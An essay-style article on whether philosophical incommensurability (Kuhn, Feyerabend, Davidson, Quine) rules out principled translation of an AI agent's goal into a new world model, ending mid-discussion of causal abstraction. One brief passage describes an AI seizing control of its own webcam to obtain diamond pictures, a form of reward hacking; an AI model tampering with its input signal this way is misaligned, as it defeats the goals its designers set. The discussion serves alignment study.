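# Whether incommensurability rules out principled translation of AI goals into new ontologies

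## Goals, world models and the idea of incommensurability

An agent, human or artificial, is in an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in the terms of one model of the world but it has come to rely on another model that lacks those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal is easy to define in classical physics because temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and the agent's model contains moving atoms. The agent then replaces that model with a quantum one that it considers more accurate. Atoms are not basic in the new model, which may not refer to them, so it is unclear what the agent should now do about the temperature.

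Philosophers of science have worried about a very similar problem since 1962, when Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend separately described certain pairs of scientific theories as incommensurable, meaning roughly that the vocabulary of one cannot define all the concepts of the other. If they were right, there may be no correct translation of the agent's goal for anyone to program. The argument for that conclusion is less direct than it seems, and it depends heavily on what counts as a translation.

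### From old states to new ones

An ontology, as AI researchers use the word, is the set of things, properties and states that an agent's model of the world contains. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. Write $O_0$ for the old ontology, $O_1$ for the new one and $U$ for the goal, so that

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}.$$

For the temperature agent, $U$ might give 1 to every classical state in which the region is at the right temperature and 0 to all other classical states. $U$ is undefined for quantum states. The agent is not even indifferent among them, since indifference would mean giving them all the same number.

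The remedy that de Blanc proposes is a mapping, φ, which assigns to each state of the new ontology a state of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state in two steps. It finds the old state that φ pairs with the new one, and it reads off the number that $U$ gives to that old state. Mathematicians write the two steps together as $U \circ \varphi$, "U after φ":

$$O_1 \xrightarrow{\ \varphi\ } O_0 \xrightarrow{\ U\ } \mathbb{R}.$$

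Running φ from new states to old ones avoids two problems. A mapping from old to new could miss some new states, leaving them without a number, and it could send two old states with different numbers to the same new state.

Often no single old state is the obvious partner for a new one, so φ may instead give a probability distribution over old states. The new goal is then an average:

$$(U\circ\varphi)(s) = \sum_{o \in O_0} \varphi(o \mid s)\, U(o).$$

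If φ counts some quantum state as 70 per cent "right temperature" and 30 per cent "too cold", that state is worth 0.7.

Any mapping φ from the new ontology to the old one yields a well-formed goal. If the old ontology has four states and the new one has five, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 such mappings, even without probabilities. One of them sends all five new states to the old state that the agent liked best, so any outcome would satisfy an agent with that goal. A candidate translation is any new goal that someone could offer as a restatement of the old one. There are always many candidates, so the claim that no translation exists must mean that no φ preserves what the old goal was about.

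*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition. It treats an ontology as a function λ that describes each item in some domain by a list of numbers, one per feature. A linear function Ψ counts as a translation from a second ontology, λ̂, only if Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ, which means that Ψ turns the second description of every item into the first. This condition rules out most of the silly mappings. It also assumes that there are items both ontologies describe, and Feyerabend in particular denied that rival theories always have neutral observations in common.

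### Ways of avoiding the crisis

An agent that never changed its ontology would not be very powerful, as de Blanc remarks, and it might also behave very strangely. *Ontology identification*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, imagines an AI that wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI can conceive only of universes made of classical atoms. Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum effects. Since the AI has no quantum hypotheses, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It would then pursue diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is unclear what it would do in ours.

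Alternatively, the goal could concern only the agent's own inputs, which stay the same through every change of model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, maximizes a reward signal that it receives as input. But people build agents for their effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. For example, an AI that wants to see pictures of diamonds can get them by seizing control of its own webcam.

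Programmers also can't wait for the final model and write the goal in its terms, because when an agent learns its model from experience, nobody knows that model when the agent is built. The goal therefore has to start as a specification that objects in the learned model will later match, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes. A change in how the model represents things is enough to break its link to the goal, even without new physics. According to LessWrong, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers a new theory of what they consist of.

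People face the same difficulty. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals that made sense within the faith have become obsolete or even nonsensical. Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023) write in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people can value depends on the concepts they use. Former believers usually still end up with values, many of them familiar. This is some evidence that goals can survive the loss of the concepts behind them, but it leaves open whether a different person could have rebuilt the same goals differently and been just as faithful to them.

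### A word from geometry

"Incommensurable" means having no common measure. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality* (Kindi, 1994) traces the word's use in Greek mathematics, where it originated. In Book X of Euclid's *Elements*, two magnitudes are commensurable if a common unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and diagonal of a square are the familiar example of an incommensurable pair. Suppose some length fitted exactly q times into the side and p times into the diagonal. Pythagoras's theorem would then give p² = 2q². But the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in p² and an odd number of times in 2q², so no such length exists.

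No unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, but the two lengths can still be compared. The diagonal is longer, at about 99/70 of the side, a fraction whose square is 2.0002. Kuhn used this point in 1976 against readers who thought he had declared rival theories incomparable. In a passage that Sankey (1993) quotes in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, Kuhn wrote that the lengths "can be compared to any required degree of precision".

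In science, incommensurability concerns concepts. Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he and Feyerabend had both claimed that terms such as "mass" and "element" often change their meaning with the theory around them, and that one theory's vocabulary then cannot define all the terms of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives a simple case. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun is a planet and the earth is not, and in Copernicus's the reverse is true. An agent told to chart every planet would have to remove the sun from its list and add the earth when it adopted Copernicus's theory. Feyerabend's own examples included temperature, the quantity that de Blanc's agent must hold steady. He thought the concept of temperature in the kinetic theory of heat was incommensurable with the one in the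 older thermodynamics.

Kuhn and Feyerabend both denied that incommensurability makes theories impossible to compare. Kuhn counted Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories as incommensurable, yet anyone can compare the planetary positions they predict. The misreading annoyed Kuhn, but it has persisted. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, still explains the thesis as the claim that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all".

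This reply only partly helps an agent with a goal. Comparing the two models gives the agent a reason to adopt the better one, but the agent can do so without knowing what to want in the new terms. The geometric case is more encouraging. A carpenter cutting a diagonal brace can use 99/70 instead of the exact square root of 2. If a goal tolerates small errors, the lack of an exact translation may matter very little.

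The threat to a goal also depends on how many terms the incommensurability thesis covers. The strong incommensurability thesis is that a change of theory changes the meaning of every term in the theory, so no statement of the old theory has an equivalent in the new one. The weak incommensurability thesis is that only a cluster of interdefined terms cannot be translated exactly, and the two theories share the rest of their language.

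Authors use such labels differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead contrasts "global" with "local" incommensurability. Feyerabend is closer to the strong thesis and the later Kuhn to the weak one, though neither fits perfectly. Kuhn called Feyerabend's claims "more sweeping than mine", but Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) says that a new theory changes the meaning of "at least some" of the old observational terms, not all of them. Sankey thinks Kuhn retreated from a much broader position, whereas McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start. Their dispute is more about Kuhn's biography than about translation, and its outcome doesn't affect whether an agent's goal can be translated.

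Moral philosophers use "incommensurable" in a different sense. They call two goods, such as a friendship and a salary, incommensurable if no single scale ranks both. An agent with a utility function $U$ does not have that problem, at least in its old ontology, because $U$ ranks every state on one scale. Its problem is that the new ontology lacks the states that $U$ ranks. Philosophers of science have a concept closer to the ethical sense, which they call methodological incommensurability. Scientists choosing between theories must weigh accuracy against simplicity or scope, and no fixed rule sets the weights. Choosing between two translations of a goal can require the same sort of weighing.

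### What would make a translation principled

Even a toy problem allows 1,024 mappings, so the question is whether any of them is better justified than the rest. A translation is principled if reasons that do not depend on arbitrary labels favour it over the alternatives.

Suppose a programmer numbers the states of both models and pairs old state 3 with new state 3. Renumbering the states would then change the agent's goal, even though nothing in the world had changed. De Blanc rules this out by requiring that the mapping φ depend only on the structure of the two models, and he offers a way to score how well a given φ matches one structure to the other.

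A principled translation should also evaluate outcomes as before wherever the old model was accurate. Classical physics describes the air in a living room well, so even a mathematically elegant translation would be wrong if the restated goal led the agent to freeze a room it used to keep at 20 degrees.

But rival candidates can pass both tests. Physicists can define temperature by the average energy of motion of the particles, or by how a system's entropy changes as it gains energy. The definitions agree for a warm gas but disagree for a very cold solid, because in quantum mechanics particles keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero. The agent's classical goal did not distinguish the two. The diamond-making AI has the same problem with carbon-14, which forms the same kind of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An AI that knew nothing of neutrons never had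 to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. According to LessWrong, carrying a goal into a new ontology can therefore settle a question of value without anyone noticing.

So we need some reason to prefer one candidate to another. For temperature, there is a decent argument for the entropy definition. Temperature defined this way still determines which way heat will flow between two bodies, and that is what thermometers respond to. It is much less clear whether such arguments are available in general.

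*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes describing Kuhn's incommensurability as the difficulty of constructing a map between two representations, and then asking whether the map works fully, partly or not at all. This is still a research question, with no measurements to support it. But it helps show what people disagree about, because each of the main positions on AI goals amounts to a claim about such a map.

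The bleakest view is that no principled translation exists. If the strong thesis is true, every φ changes the subject, and $U \circ \varphi$ is a new goal merely derived from the old one. Another view is that there are too many translations. Several candidates ignore labels and keep all the old verdicts, and no fact favours one over another, so the translation is underdetermined. A more hopeful view is that most of the goal may carry over. On the weak thesis, φ is clear for the great majority of states and doubtful only for those that involve a few displaced concepts, as it is for diamonds made of carbon-14. Finally, the translation may be a choice that the facts do not force but that someone can make for good reasons, like the choice of the entropy definition. A person could accept both of these last two views, relying on continuity for ordinary states and on judgment for the odd ones.

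## The view that no translation is possible

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard mid-century account of how a new scientific theory absorbs an old one, which he called reduction. In a reduction, scientists deduce the old theory's laws from the new theory, and the old terms keep their meanings. If science always worked like this, a change of ontology would hardly threaten an agent's goal, because the agent could deduce from its new model which situations satisfy the old terms. Feyerabend argued in 1962 that very general theories rarely, if ever, reduce in this way. His argument is the best support for the view that no mapping φ is faithful.

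### From meaning to replacement

The argument starts from Feyerabend's claim that a term gets its meaning from the theory in which people use it, even if the term describes something they observe. Someone who sees a voltmeter's needle move needs a theory to know that it indicates voltage, and what voltage is. Chemists who believed that burning involves a substance called phlogiston weighed a body before and after burning to measure the phlogiston it had lost or gained. A modern chemist could get the same weights from the same balance, but would give a completely different account of what they measure. Feyerabend held that the same is true of human senses. A feeling may cause someone to say "this is hot", but it doesn't determine what "hot" means.

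On this view, some of the principles behind the old terms contradict the new theory. Anyone who accepts the new theory has to drop both those principles and the old concepts. The new ontology therefore replaces the old one instead of absorbing it.

Finally, a deduction works only if the terms mean the same in the premises and the conclusion. If the terms change meaning between an old theory and a new one, nobody can deduce a statement of the old theory from the new one, and no statement of one can contradict a statement of the other. For example, if "fell" means "moved down under its own inner force" in one theory and "moved down under gravity" in the other, then "the ball fell" in the first doesn't contradict "the ball did not fall" in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this lack of deductive relations was all that Feyerabend meant by incommensurability.

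That inner force comes from Feyerabend's most detailed example. Many medieval physicists believed that anything in motion needs something to keep pushing it. To explain why a stone flies on after it leaves the hand, some supposed that the hand gives the stone an inner force, its impetus. They held that a body's impetus stays constant in empty space if no outside force acts on it. This sounds just like Newton's first law, and the proposed measure of impetus, mass times velocity, is the same as that of Newtonian momentum.

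An agent with the goal of keeping a stone's impetus at ten units might therefore replace "impetus" with "momentum", which has the right value. But impetus is what keeps the stone moving, whereas momentum is a result of its motion. A force could push the stone, but in Newton's theory the force on a body moving at constant velocity is zero. So neither momentum nor force has both the value and the role of impetus.

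Feyerabend made these claims only about universal theories, such as Newton's mechanics or quantum theory, and only when people take them as descriptions of reality. He thought Nagel's account worked fairly well for generalizations like "all ravens are black". This restriction matters for AI because many changes in an agent's model will be more like learning about ravens than replacing Newton's mechanics.

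### Temperature in two theories

Temperature is a harder case for anyone who hopes to translate, because average molecular energy seems such an obvious translation.

Thermodynamics, the older science of heat, defines temperature without mentioning molecules. Imagine an ideal engine that can run equally well forwards or backwards. It takes in heat Q′ from a hot body and gives out heat Q″ to a cold one. The ratio of the two temperatures is then, by definition, the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

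$$\frac{T'}{T''} = \frac{Q'}{Q''}.$$

If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives out 300, the hot body's temperature is 4/3 of the cold body's, measured from absolute zero. The ratio must also be unique and independent of what the engine is made of or runs on.

Feyerabend pointed out that these conditions together imply the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, in which heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Roughly, if heat could sometimes flow back, the same engine working between the same two bodies would give different ratios on different occasions, so no single ratio could define temperature.

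But in the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and because molecules move at random, a little more energy sometimes passes from the cold side to the hot side than the other way. Nothing in the kinetic theory has exactly the property called temperature in thermodynamics.

Nagel answered by linking the two theories with the hypothesis that whatever has a certain temperature in the old sense also has a certain average molecular energy. Feyerabend replied that this hypothesis is false, because nothing in nature exactly satisfies the old definition. People can redefine "temperature" as average molecular energy, but then, as Nagel agreed, the word has a new meaning.

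In a litre of air, the random fluctuations in energy amount to several parts in a trillion, too small for any thermometer to show. This doesn't refute Feyerabend, who accepted that such theories can agree within the limits of measurement. His claim is that if the definition of a concept implies a false law, then strictly speaking the concept applies to nothing.

### What happens to the goal

Suppose de Blanc's temperature agent has the thermodynamic concept of temperature and then adopts the kinetic theory. If it takes its goal literally, it finds no state of the world that contains a region at the right temperature. It therefore scores every state zero and has no reason to prefer a warm room to a frozen one.

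The agent could instead adopt a goal about average molecular energy. For that it needs a mapping φ from states of the molecules to old thermodynamic states, which plays the same role as Nagel's linking hypothesis. If Feyerabend is right, the agent can't discover that φ is true, because no such link is true by the standards of its new theory, so a programmer has to stipulate one. Evidence could not show that one φ is more faithful than another, because no old statement agrees or conflicts with a new one. The agent can't appeal to its observations either, because "the thermometer reads 20 degrees" has also changed its meaning. On this view $U \circ \varphi$ may be a sensible goal, but it replaces the old goal and is no more the same goal than one written from scratch would be.

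Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, applied Feyerabend's argument to AI goals and came to a milder conclusion. The thesis divides the problem of carrying a goal into a new ontology into several problems of different difficulty. The easiest cases are those with bridge laws, which are laws that link a term of one theory to a term of the other. Suppose the old theory has a law that everything with property S₁ also has property S₂. To reduce this law, one finds properties P₁ and P₂ in the new theory such that

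$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x.$$

The first two formulas are the bridge laws. An agent that knows them can restate any goal about S₁ or S₂ as a goal about P₁ or P₂.

Bridge laws fail in cases of multiple realizability, where one old category corresponds to many different things in the new ontology. People and chimpanzees can both feel pain although their brains differ, and different combinations of genes can produce the same eye colour. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent can sometimes solve such cases by collecting more data, but warns that it may not know what it is missing. An agent that knows of only one gene combination that affects eye colour won't realize it has the problem. Still, multiple realizability doesn't rule out a faithful mapping, because φ can pair any number of new states with the same old state, but finding them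 all is difficult for the agent.

Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case, because neither logic nor more data will solve it. Two incommensurable theories can explain the same data using different concepts. An agent that moved from Newton's physics to Einstein's would have to reinterpret "mass", which would require some understanding of the theories behind the word. Pärnpuu leaves open whether machines can have such understanding, noting only that some people would call the problem impossible.

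Pärnpuu gives the molecular theory of heat as an example of an easy case, but Feyerabend used it as an example of incommensurability. I think both classifications are defensible because they suit different goals.

An agent that has to keep a room at 20 degrees can translate temperature as average molecular energy well enough for its purpose. An agent whose goal was to find a body that obeys the strict second law would have no translation at all. So the incommensurability of two theories doesn't by itself show that a particular goal is lost, because that also depends on how much of the old concept the goal needs.

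### Davidson's objection

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that two sets of concepts could be so different that no translation between them is possible. He quoted Feyerabend's own summary of his argument and found that it established less than it seemed to. In Davidson's example, a Minister of Scientific Language orders people to stop talking about feelings and to talk about brain states instead. For all the minister knows, people will use the new phrases just as they used the old words. A change in vocabulary, or in which sentences people accept, doesn't by itself show that their concepts have changed. Davidson suggested that scientists on the two sides of a revolution may be "only words apart".

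Davidson's main argument is against total failure of translation. He asks what would make a creature's speech a language if we could translate none of it. One answer is that its words organize the world. But organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, and if a language sorts the same things as ours, we can largely translate it. Another answer is that the creature's sentences fit the evidence. Davidson replies that fitting all possible evidence just means being true. A wholly alien set of concepts would then have to be "largely true but not translatable".

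Donald Davidson thought we could make no sense of the idea of a creature whose sentences are true but untranslatable, because we understand truth in a foreign language only through translation. He relied on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for German, for example, to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we cannot say what it would be for the creature's sentences to be true.

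This argument probably doesn't apply to an agent that built both models itself. Davidson's interpreter is an outsider who starts with only the sentences a speaker holds true. The agent has its old model in memory and can run it on any input to see which state results. It also knows that this is a model of the world, because it relied on it until the upgrade. It might still find no translation. The argument is stronger against a person who inspects an AI from outside and declares its concepts wholly untranslatable, since that person would need evidence that they are concepts at all.

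Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. An agent that has upgraded its ontology many times could answer that question from its own records, so the chain is a more serious possibility for the agent than for us. Suppose each upgrade changes 1 per cent of the goal's verdicts, independently of the others. After 100 upgrades, only about 37 per cent of the verdicts will never have changed. A goal could be almost entirely lost in this way even though every translation was good.

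Davidson allowed that partial failures of translation make sense if they are local enough, because we can say exactly what is missing when we can translate everything around it. But he added that when others seem to think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to decide whether they have different concepts or just different beliefs. If your friend calls a ketch a yawl, they may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. So although his argument counts against the view that no translation exists, it offers little support for a single correct φ. It makes it more plausible that there are several translations, as his teacher W. V. Quine had argued.

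### An agent with two languages

In *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, Sankey distinguishes translating a theory from understanding it. A bilingual speaker can understand an expression in one language that has no equivalent in the other, and a scientist can understand a rival theory in the same way. Kuhn also came to think that historians learn an old science as a second language. In an earlier overview, Sankey argued that this distinction largely protects incommensurability from Davidson's criticism, provided that only some specialized vocabulary resists translation.

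Feyerabend would have agreed about the bilingual speaker. He remarked that children learn their first language without translating it from another. He also allowed that one person may use incommensurable concepts on different occasions, and ruled out only using them together in the same argument.

An agent could therefore keep its old model and run the new one beside it. But it also has to act on its goal. A historian can understand "impetus" without acting on it, whereas the agent has to reason that if it opens a valve, the molecules will slow down, and then the region will be at the right temperature. The first part of that reasoning uses the new concepts and the last part uses the old one, and Feyerabend ruled out arguments that mix concepts in this way.

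There is a way around this, which is to let the two models exchange nothing but sensor readings. For each new state s, the new model predicts which readings x the agent would get. The old model takes those readings and infers an old state o, and $U$ gives that state a number. The two models together define a mapping:

$$\varphi(o \mid s) = \sum_x P_0(o \mid x)\,P_1(x \mid s).$$

Here P₁ is the new model's probability for the readings and P₀ is the old model's probability for the old state. This does not define any old concept in new terms. The readings are the same strings of numbers whichever model interprets them, and Feyerabend's own distinction between the cause of an observation and its meaning allows for this.

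The resulting mapping φ can be bad. The agent gave up its old model because the model was wrong about something, and the model's inferences about that thing may be worthless, as with the diamond-making AI's belief in a giant computer behind its camera. The mapping also can't distinguish a warm room from a faked thermometer signal. But it isn't an arbitrary stipulation, because it depends only on the two models and the sensors they share, and that is enough to contradict the strong thesis.

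### How incommensurable theories compete

Feyerabend needed something similar, because if no statement of one theory can contradict a statement of the other, it is unclear how an experiment could favour one of them. He answered that scientists don't have to compare theories statement by statement, and gave the example of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid.

A grain in Brownian motion keeps moving against the resistance of the fluid by drawing heat from it, which the strict second law of thermodynamics forbids. To show the violation directly, physicists would have had to measure the grain's exact motion and check that the fluid lost the matching amount of heat, which was far beyond what any experiment could do. Physicists who worked only with thermodynamics would never have found that Brownian motion refutes the law. Einstein instead used the kinetic theory to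 calculate the statistical properties of the motion, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his results. The kinetic theory prevailed because it predicted something that thermodynamics could not explain.

This still leaves the question of what counts as a successful prediction when the two theories give every observation a different meaning. Feyerabend proposed a test that involves only behaviour. He imagined a robot with no sense organs but with a theory and the starting conditions built into it. The theory is a good instrument of prediction if, in some domain, the robot acts just like sentient beings who don't know the theory but have learned to find their way around. In a footnote he added that the robot and the sentient beings must have the same motivations.

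That footnote is hard to reconcile with the strong view about goals, because its comparison depends on the assumption that a robot with the theory and a being without it can want the same thing. If every change of theory replaced every goal, the comparison would be impossible.

The same test can show whether a given φ keeps the old verdicts where the old model was accurate. One agent gets the old model and the goal $U$, another gets the new model and the goal $U \circ \varphi$, and we compare what they do in situations where the old model was accurate. Feyerabend admitted that his criterion is partly subjective, because the theories people believe affect how they behave. But the criterion still gives a reason to reject some candidate translations, and on the strong view there should be no such reasons.

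### Where the argument is weakest

The claim that old and new theories conflict is the best supported part of the argument. It is hard to deny that impetus has no exact counterpart in Newton's physics. Sankey holds that nobody has established a case of incommensurability, but he grants that this depends on what counts as one. An agent whose goal really was about impetus would have a problem whether or not we called it incommensurability.

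The strong thesis, that every term changes its meaning, is much harder to defend, and it fits badly with the claim that the theories conflict. To show that impetus can't be defined in Newton's physics, Feyerabend assumed that "force" means the same in both theories. He recognized that a critic could deny this, and answered that he could use "cause" instead. If the critic insisted that "cause" had changed its meaning too, that would only make impetus harder to define. This is true, but if the theories have no terms in common, it is hard to say what they disagree about, or why accepting one should mean giving up the principles of the other. Feyerabend later held that such theories are incompatible accounts of reality even though their sentences don't contradict each other, but this position seems to need some common terms as well. His examples support the weak thesis better than the strong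 one.

The strong conclusion also requires that nothing outside the two theories can connect them. This is at least arguable for people, because their beliefs may affect what they see, but it is much less plausible for an artificial agent with a stored record of its sensor readings.

The weakest premise is that a goal can't survive a change in the meaning of the words that express it. Feyerabend never defended this premise, because he wasn't writing about goals. A goal might survive if the words still refer to the same things, or if the agent still acts in the same way. Feyerabend discussed an objection about a layman who knows nothing of molecules and says that some milk has a temperature of 10 degrees. He replied that someone who accepts the molecular theory can't consistently keep the layman's concept, and he may have been right. But if the layman and a physicist both want the same milk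 kept at 10 degrees, one refrigerator setting will satisfy them both.

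## The view that many translations fit equally well

The layman and the physicist behave alike towards the milk, which suggests that they want the same thing. Quine thought behaviour was the only evidence for what people mean, but he also argued that all of a speaker's behaviour, actual and possible, fits several conflicting translations. On this view, an agent in an ontological crisis would easily find several mappings φ that fitted everything it had ever said or done, but it would have no further evidence for choosing between them.

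### The linguist and the rabbit

In his 1960 argument, Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. At first the linguist has to guess even the words for yes and no, and can do so by repeating the speaker's own statements back and taking the usual response to be "yes".

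After enough trials, the linguist can be as sure of the sentence "Gavagai" as scientists are of any well-tested generalization. It is harder to tell what the word "gavagai" refers to, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a stage of a rabbit (a brief slice of the animal's life). The speaker would say yes on the same occasions whichever of the three the word refers to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its present stage.

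The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one from yesterday, since one rabbit has many stages. But the question uses the native phrase for "is the same as". If a rival linguist translates that phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's "yes" fits stages equally well. Each new test brings in more words, whose translations the rival can also adjust.

Quine thought that facts about meaning have to come from facts about how speakers are disposed to behave, so if several translations fit those facts equally well, none of them is the correct one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he did not mean that the right answer is hard to find.

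Suppose an agent wants as many gavagai as possible and must choose between ten rabbits that live for one year and five that live for three. If it counts animals, it will prefer the ten. If it counts daily stages of rabbits, it will prefer the five, which supply 5,475 stages rather than 3,650. A careful translator who chose stages would also adjust "as many as possible" to cancel the difference, but an agent that simply feeds "gavagai" into its new model's counting routine would not.

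Quine held that even a bilingual's sense of which sentences match is just another translation manual, and that another bilingual could speak both languages equally well and match their sentences differently. The same problem applies to an agent that keeps its old model beside its new one. The agent has much more evidence than Quine's linguist, but it still needs a reason to link a part of one model to a part of the other.

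Quine later stressed that "gavagai" illustrates only the milder of two claims, that what a word refers to can vary while the translation of the whole sentence stays the same. The stronger claim is that two translation manuals could both fit all behaviour and yet give conflicting translations of a whole sentence, so that one might be true and the other false. Quine had no real example of this, because linguists would have to decipher the same language from scratch twice. If true, the stronger claim would be a bigger problem for translating an agent's goal, but it has much less support.

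### Too many translations or none

Kuhn at first treated Quine as an ally. As Sankey recounts, Kuhn cited the "gavagai" case in 1970 to show how hard it is to translate a language with different concepts. In 1976 he wrote that, unlike Quine, he thought people could find out, with difficulty, what foreign words refer to. By 1983 he had separated his view from Quine's, saying that Quine's linguist is learning a new language and that whether anyone can translate it into English is a separate question.

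Quine holds that there are many adequate translations, while Kuhn holds that there isn't even one. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability and the indeterminacy of translation*, argues that these views are incompatible if behaviour is the only evidence. Kuhn's complaint that translation loses part of the meaning also assumes that there is meaning over and above what speakers do, an assumption Quine rejects.

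Kuhn could accept a weaker kind of indeterminacy, in which a translator has no exact equivalent for a word but has two equally inexact ones. He remarked that "the best compromise for one purpose may not be the best for another". The agent with a goal about impetus is in this position when it has to choose between momentum and force. The two definitions of temperature are closer to Quine's case, because both fit everything the classical agent had reason to say.

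An agent translating impetus can list what each candidate loses and ask which loss matters more for its purpose. It can't do this in a tie of Quine's kind, because neither candidate loses anything.

### Swapping London for Everest

Quine's later argument, which doesn't require an unknown language, uses a proxy function. This is a rule that pairs each thing in the world with exactly one thing, and never pairs two things with the same one. In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) discusses the example of a function f that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London, and pairs everything else with itself.

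Start with the ordinary manual, in which "London" refers to London and "is foggy" applies to foggy things. Then make two changes.

1. Shift the names. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), so "London" refers to Everest.
2. Shift the predicates to match. "Is foggy" now applies to a thing if f sends something foggy to it. It applies to Everest if London is foggy.

The shifts cancel. Suppose London is the only one of the three with any fog.

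| Sentence | Name refers to (ordinary) | Name refers to (shifted) | What has to be foggy, on both manuals | Result on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London is foggy" | London | Everest | London | true |
| "Everest is foggy" | Everest | the Moon | Everest | false |
| "The Moon is foggy" | the Moon | London | the Moon | false |

In general, if F is the set of foggy things and f(F) is the set of their partners, then

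$$a \in F \iff f(a) \in f(F),$$

because f never gives two things the same partner. The same trick works for relations such as "is north of", and for sentences with "all" and "some". The two manuals therefore agree on the truth of every sentence, although they disagree about what all three names refer to.

Suppose a robot's old goal is to deliver fog lamps to London, and its new control system takes destinations from the new model. Under the ordinary manual the destination is in England, and under the shifted manual it is in the Himalayas, a difference that no test of the robot's old sentences could have revealed.

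However, the robot goes wrong only because it translated half of its goal. The shifted manual also changes the meaning of "deliver to". Delivering lamps to Everest in the shifted sense is delivering them to London in the ordinary sense, so a robot that used the shifted manual for the whole goal would drive to London.

This makes the argument less of a threat to goals than it first appears. If $U$ scores whole states and φ translates whole states, reshuffling the names within a state does not change any score. The danger arises when programmers attach a goal to a single part of a model, such as a variable that seems to stand for diamonds, and assume the other parts mean what they expect.

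Reynolds doubts that the two manuals are equally good even by Quine's standards. Suppose someone standing in thick London fog found convincing evidence that Everest had never existed. They would still accept "London is foggy" but no longer accept the shifted translation, because it mentions a mountain they don't believe in. Quine's defenders could change the rule so that f sends London to Everest if Everest exists and otherwise leaves London alone. Reynolds replies that the shifted translation also permits inferences that the original sentence doesn't. But he admits that this second mismatch would arise even if f moved nothing, so it is weak evidence about what "London" refers to.

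The point about Everest is a decent reason for an agent to avoid some mappings, because a goal about London that depends on Everest could fail when the agent revises its beliefs about mountains. Each unnecessary dependency in φ is another thing a later upgrade could break. The amended rule avoids this objection, but the agent would have to keep amending it as its model changed.

### Underdetermined or arbitrary

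Many translations can fit the evidence equally well without every translation being acceptable. A choice of translation is underdetermined if the evidence leaves several options tied, even if it has ruled out nearly all the others. The choice is arbitrary if no evidence counts for or against any of the options.

Quine claimed only that the evidence underdetermines translation. He denied that one translation manual is uniquely right, but he still spoke of better and worse ones. A linguist who translated "Gavagai" as "There's an owl" would run into trouble the next time speakers said it on seeing a rabbit. Quine thought the evidence also settles how to translate words like "not" and "and", so a translation on which people calmly accept contradictions is probably a bad one.

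The toy problem with four old states and five new ones has 1,024 possible mappings. Suppose the agent's sensor readings settle which old state goes with each of three new states. That leaves 4² = 16 mappings. Suppose also that the agent's goal assigns a value of 1 to one old state and 0 to the other three. The 16 mappings then yield only four different goals, because each of the two unsettled states has a value of either 1 or 0. All four goals agree about the three settled states, so an agent that can stay within those three never has to choose among them.

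The number of surviving mappings matters less than whether they differ over anything the agent is likely to do. If two definitions of temperature differ only near absolute zero, the difference is harmless in a thermostat but could matter a great deal in a laboratory refrigerator.

### Mappings without limits

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have encountered arbitrary choices between translations. To explain how a network solves a task, they often propose a simple algorithm and look for a mapping between the network's internal numbers and the algorithm's variables. To test the mapping, they run the network on one input, replace the numbers that supposedly encode a variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. This approach is called causal abstraction.

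In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that the method is trivial if there is no limit on the mapping. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. These include that different inputs always produce different internal states at every layer, and that every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output. Since the internal state still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can supply whatever structure the algorithm needs, whether or not the network had it.

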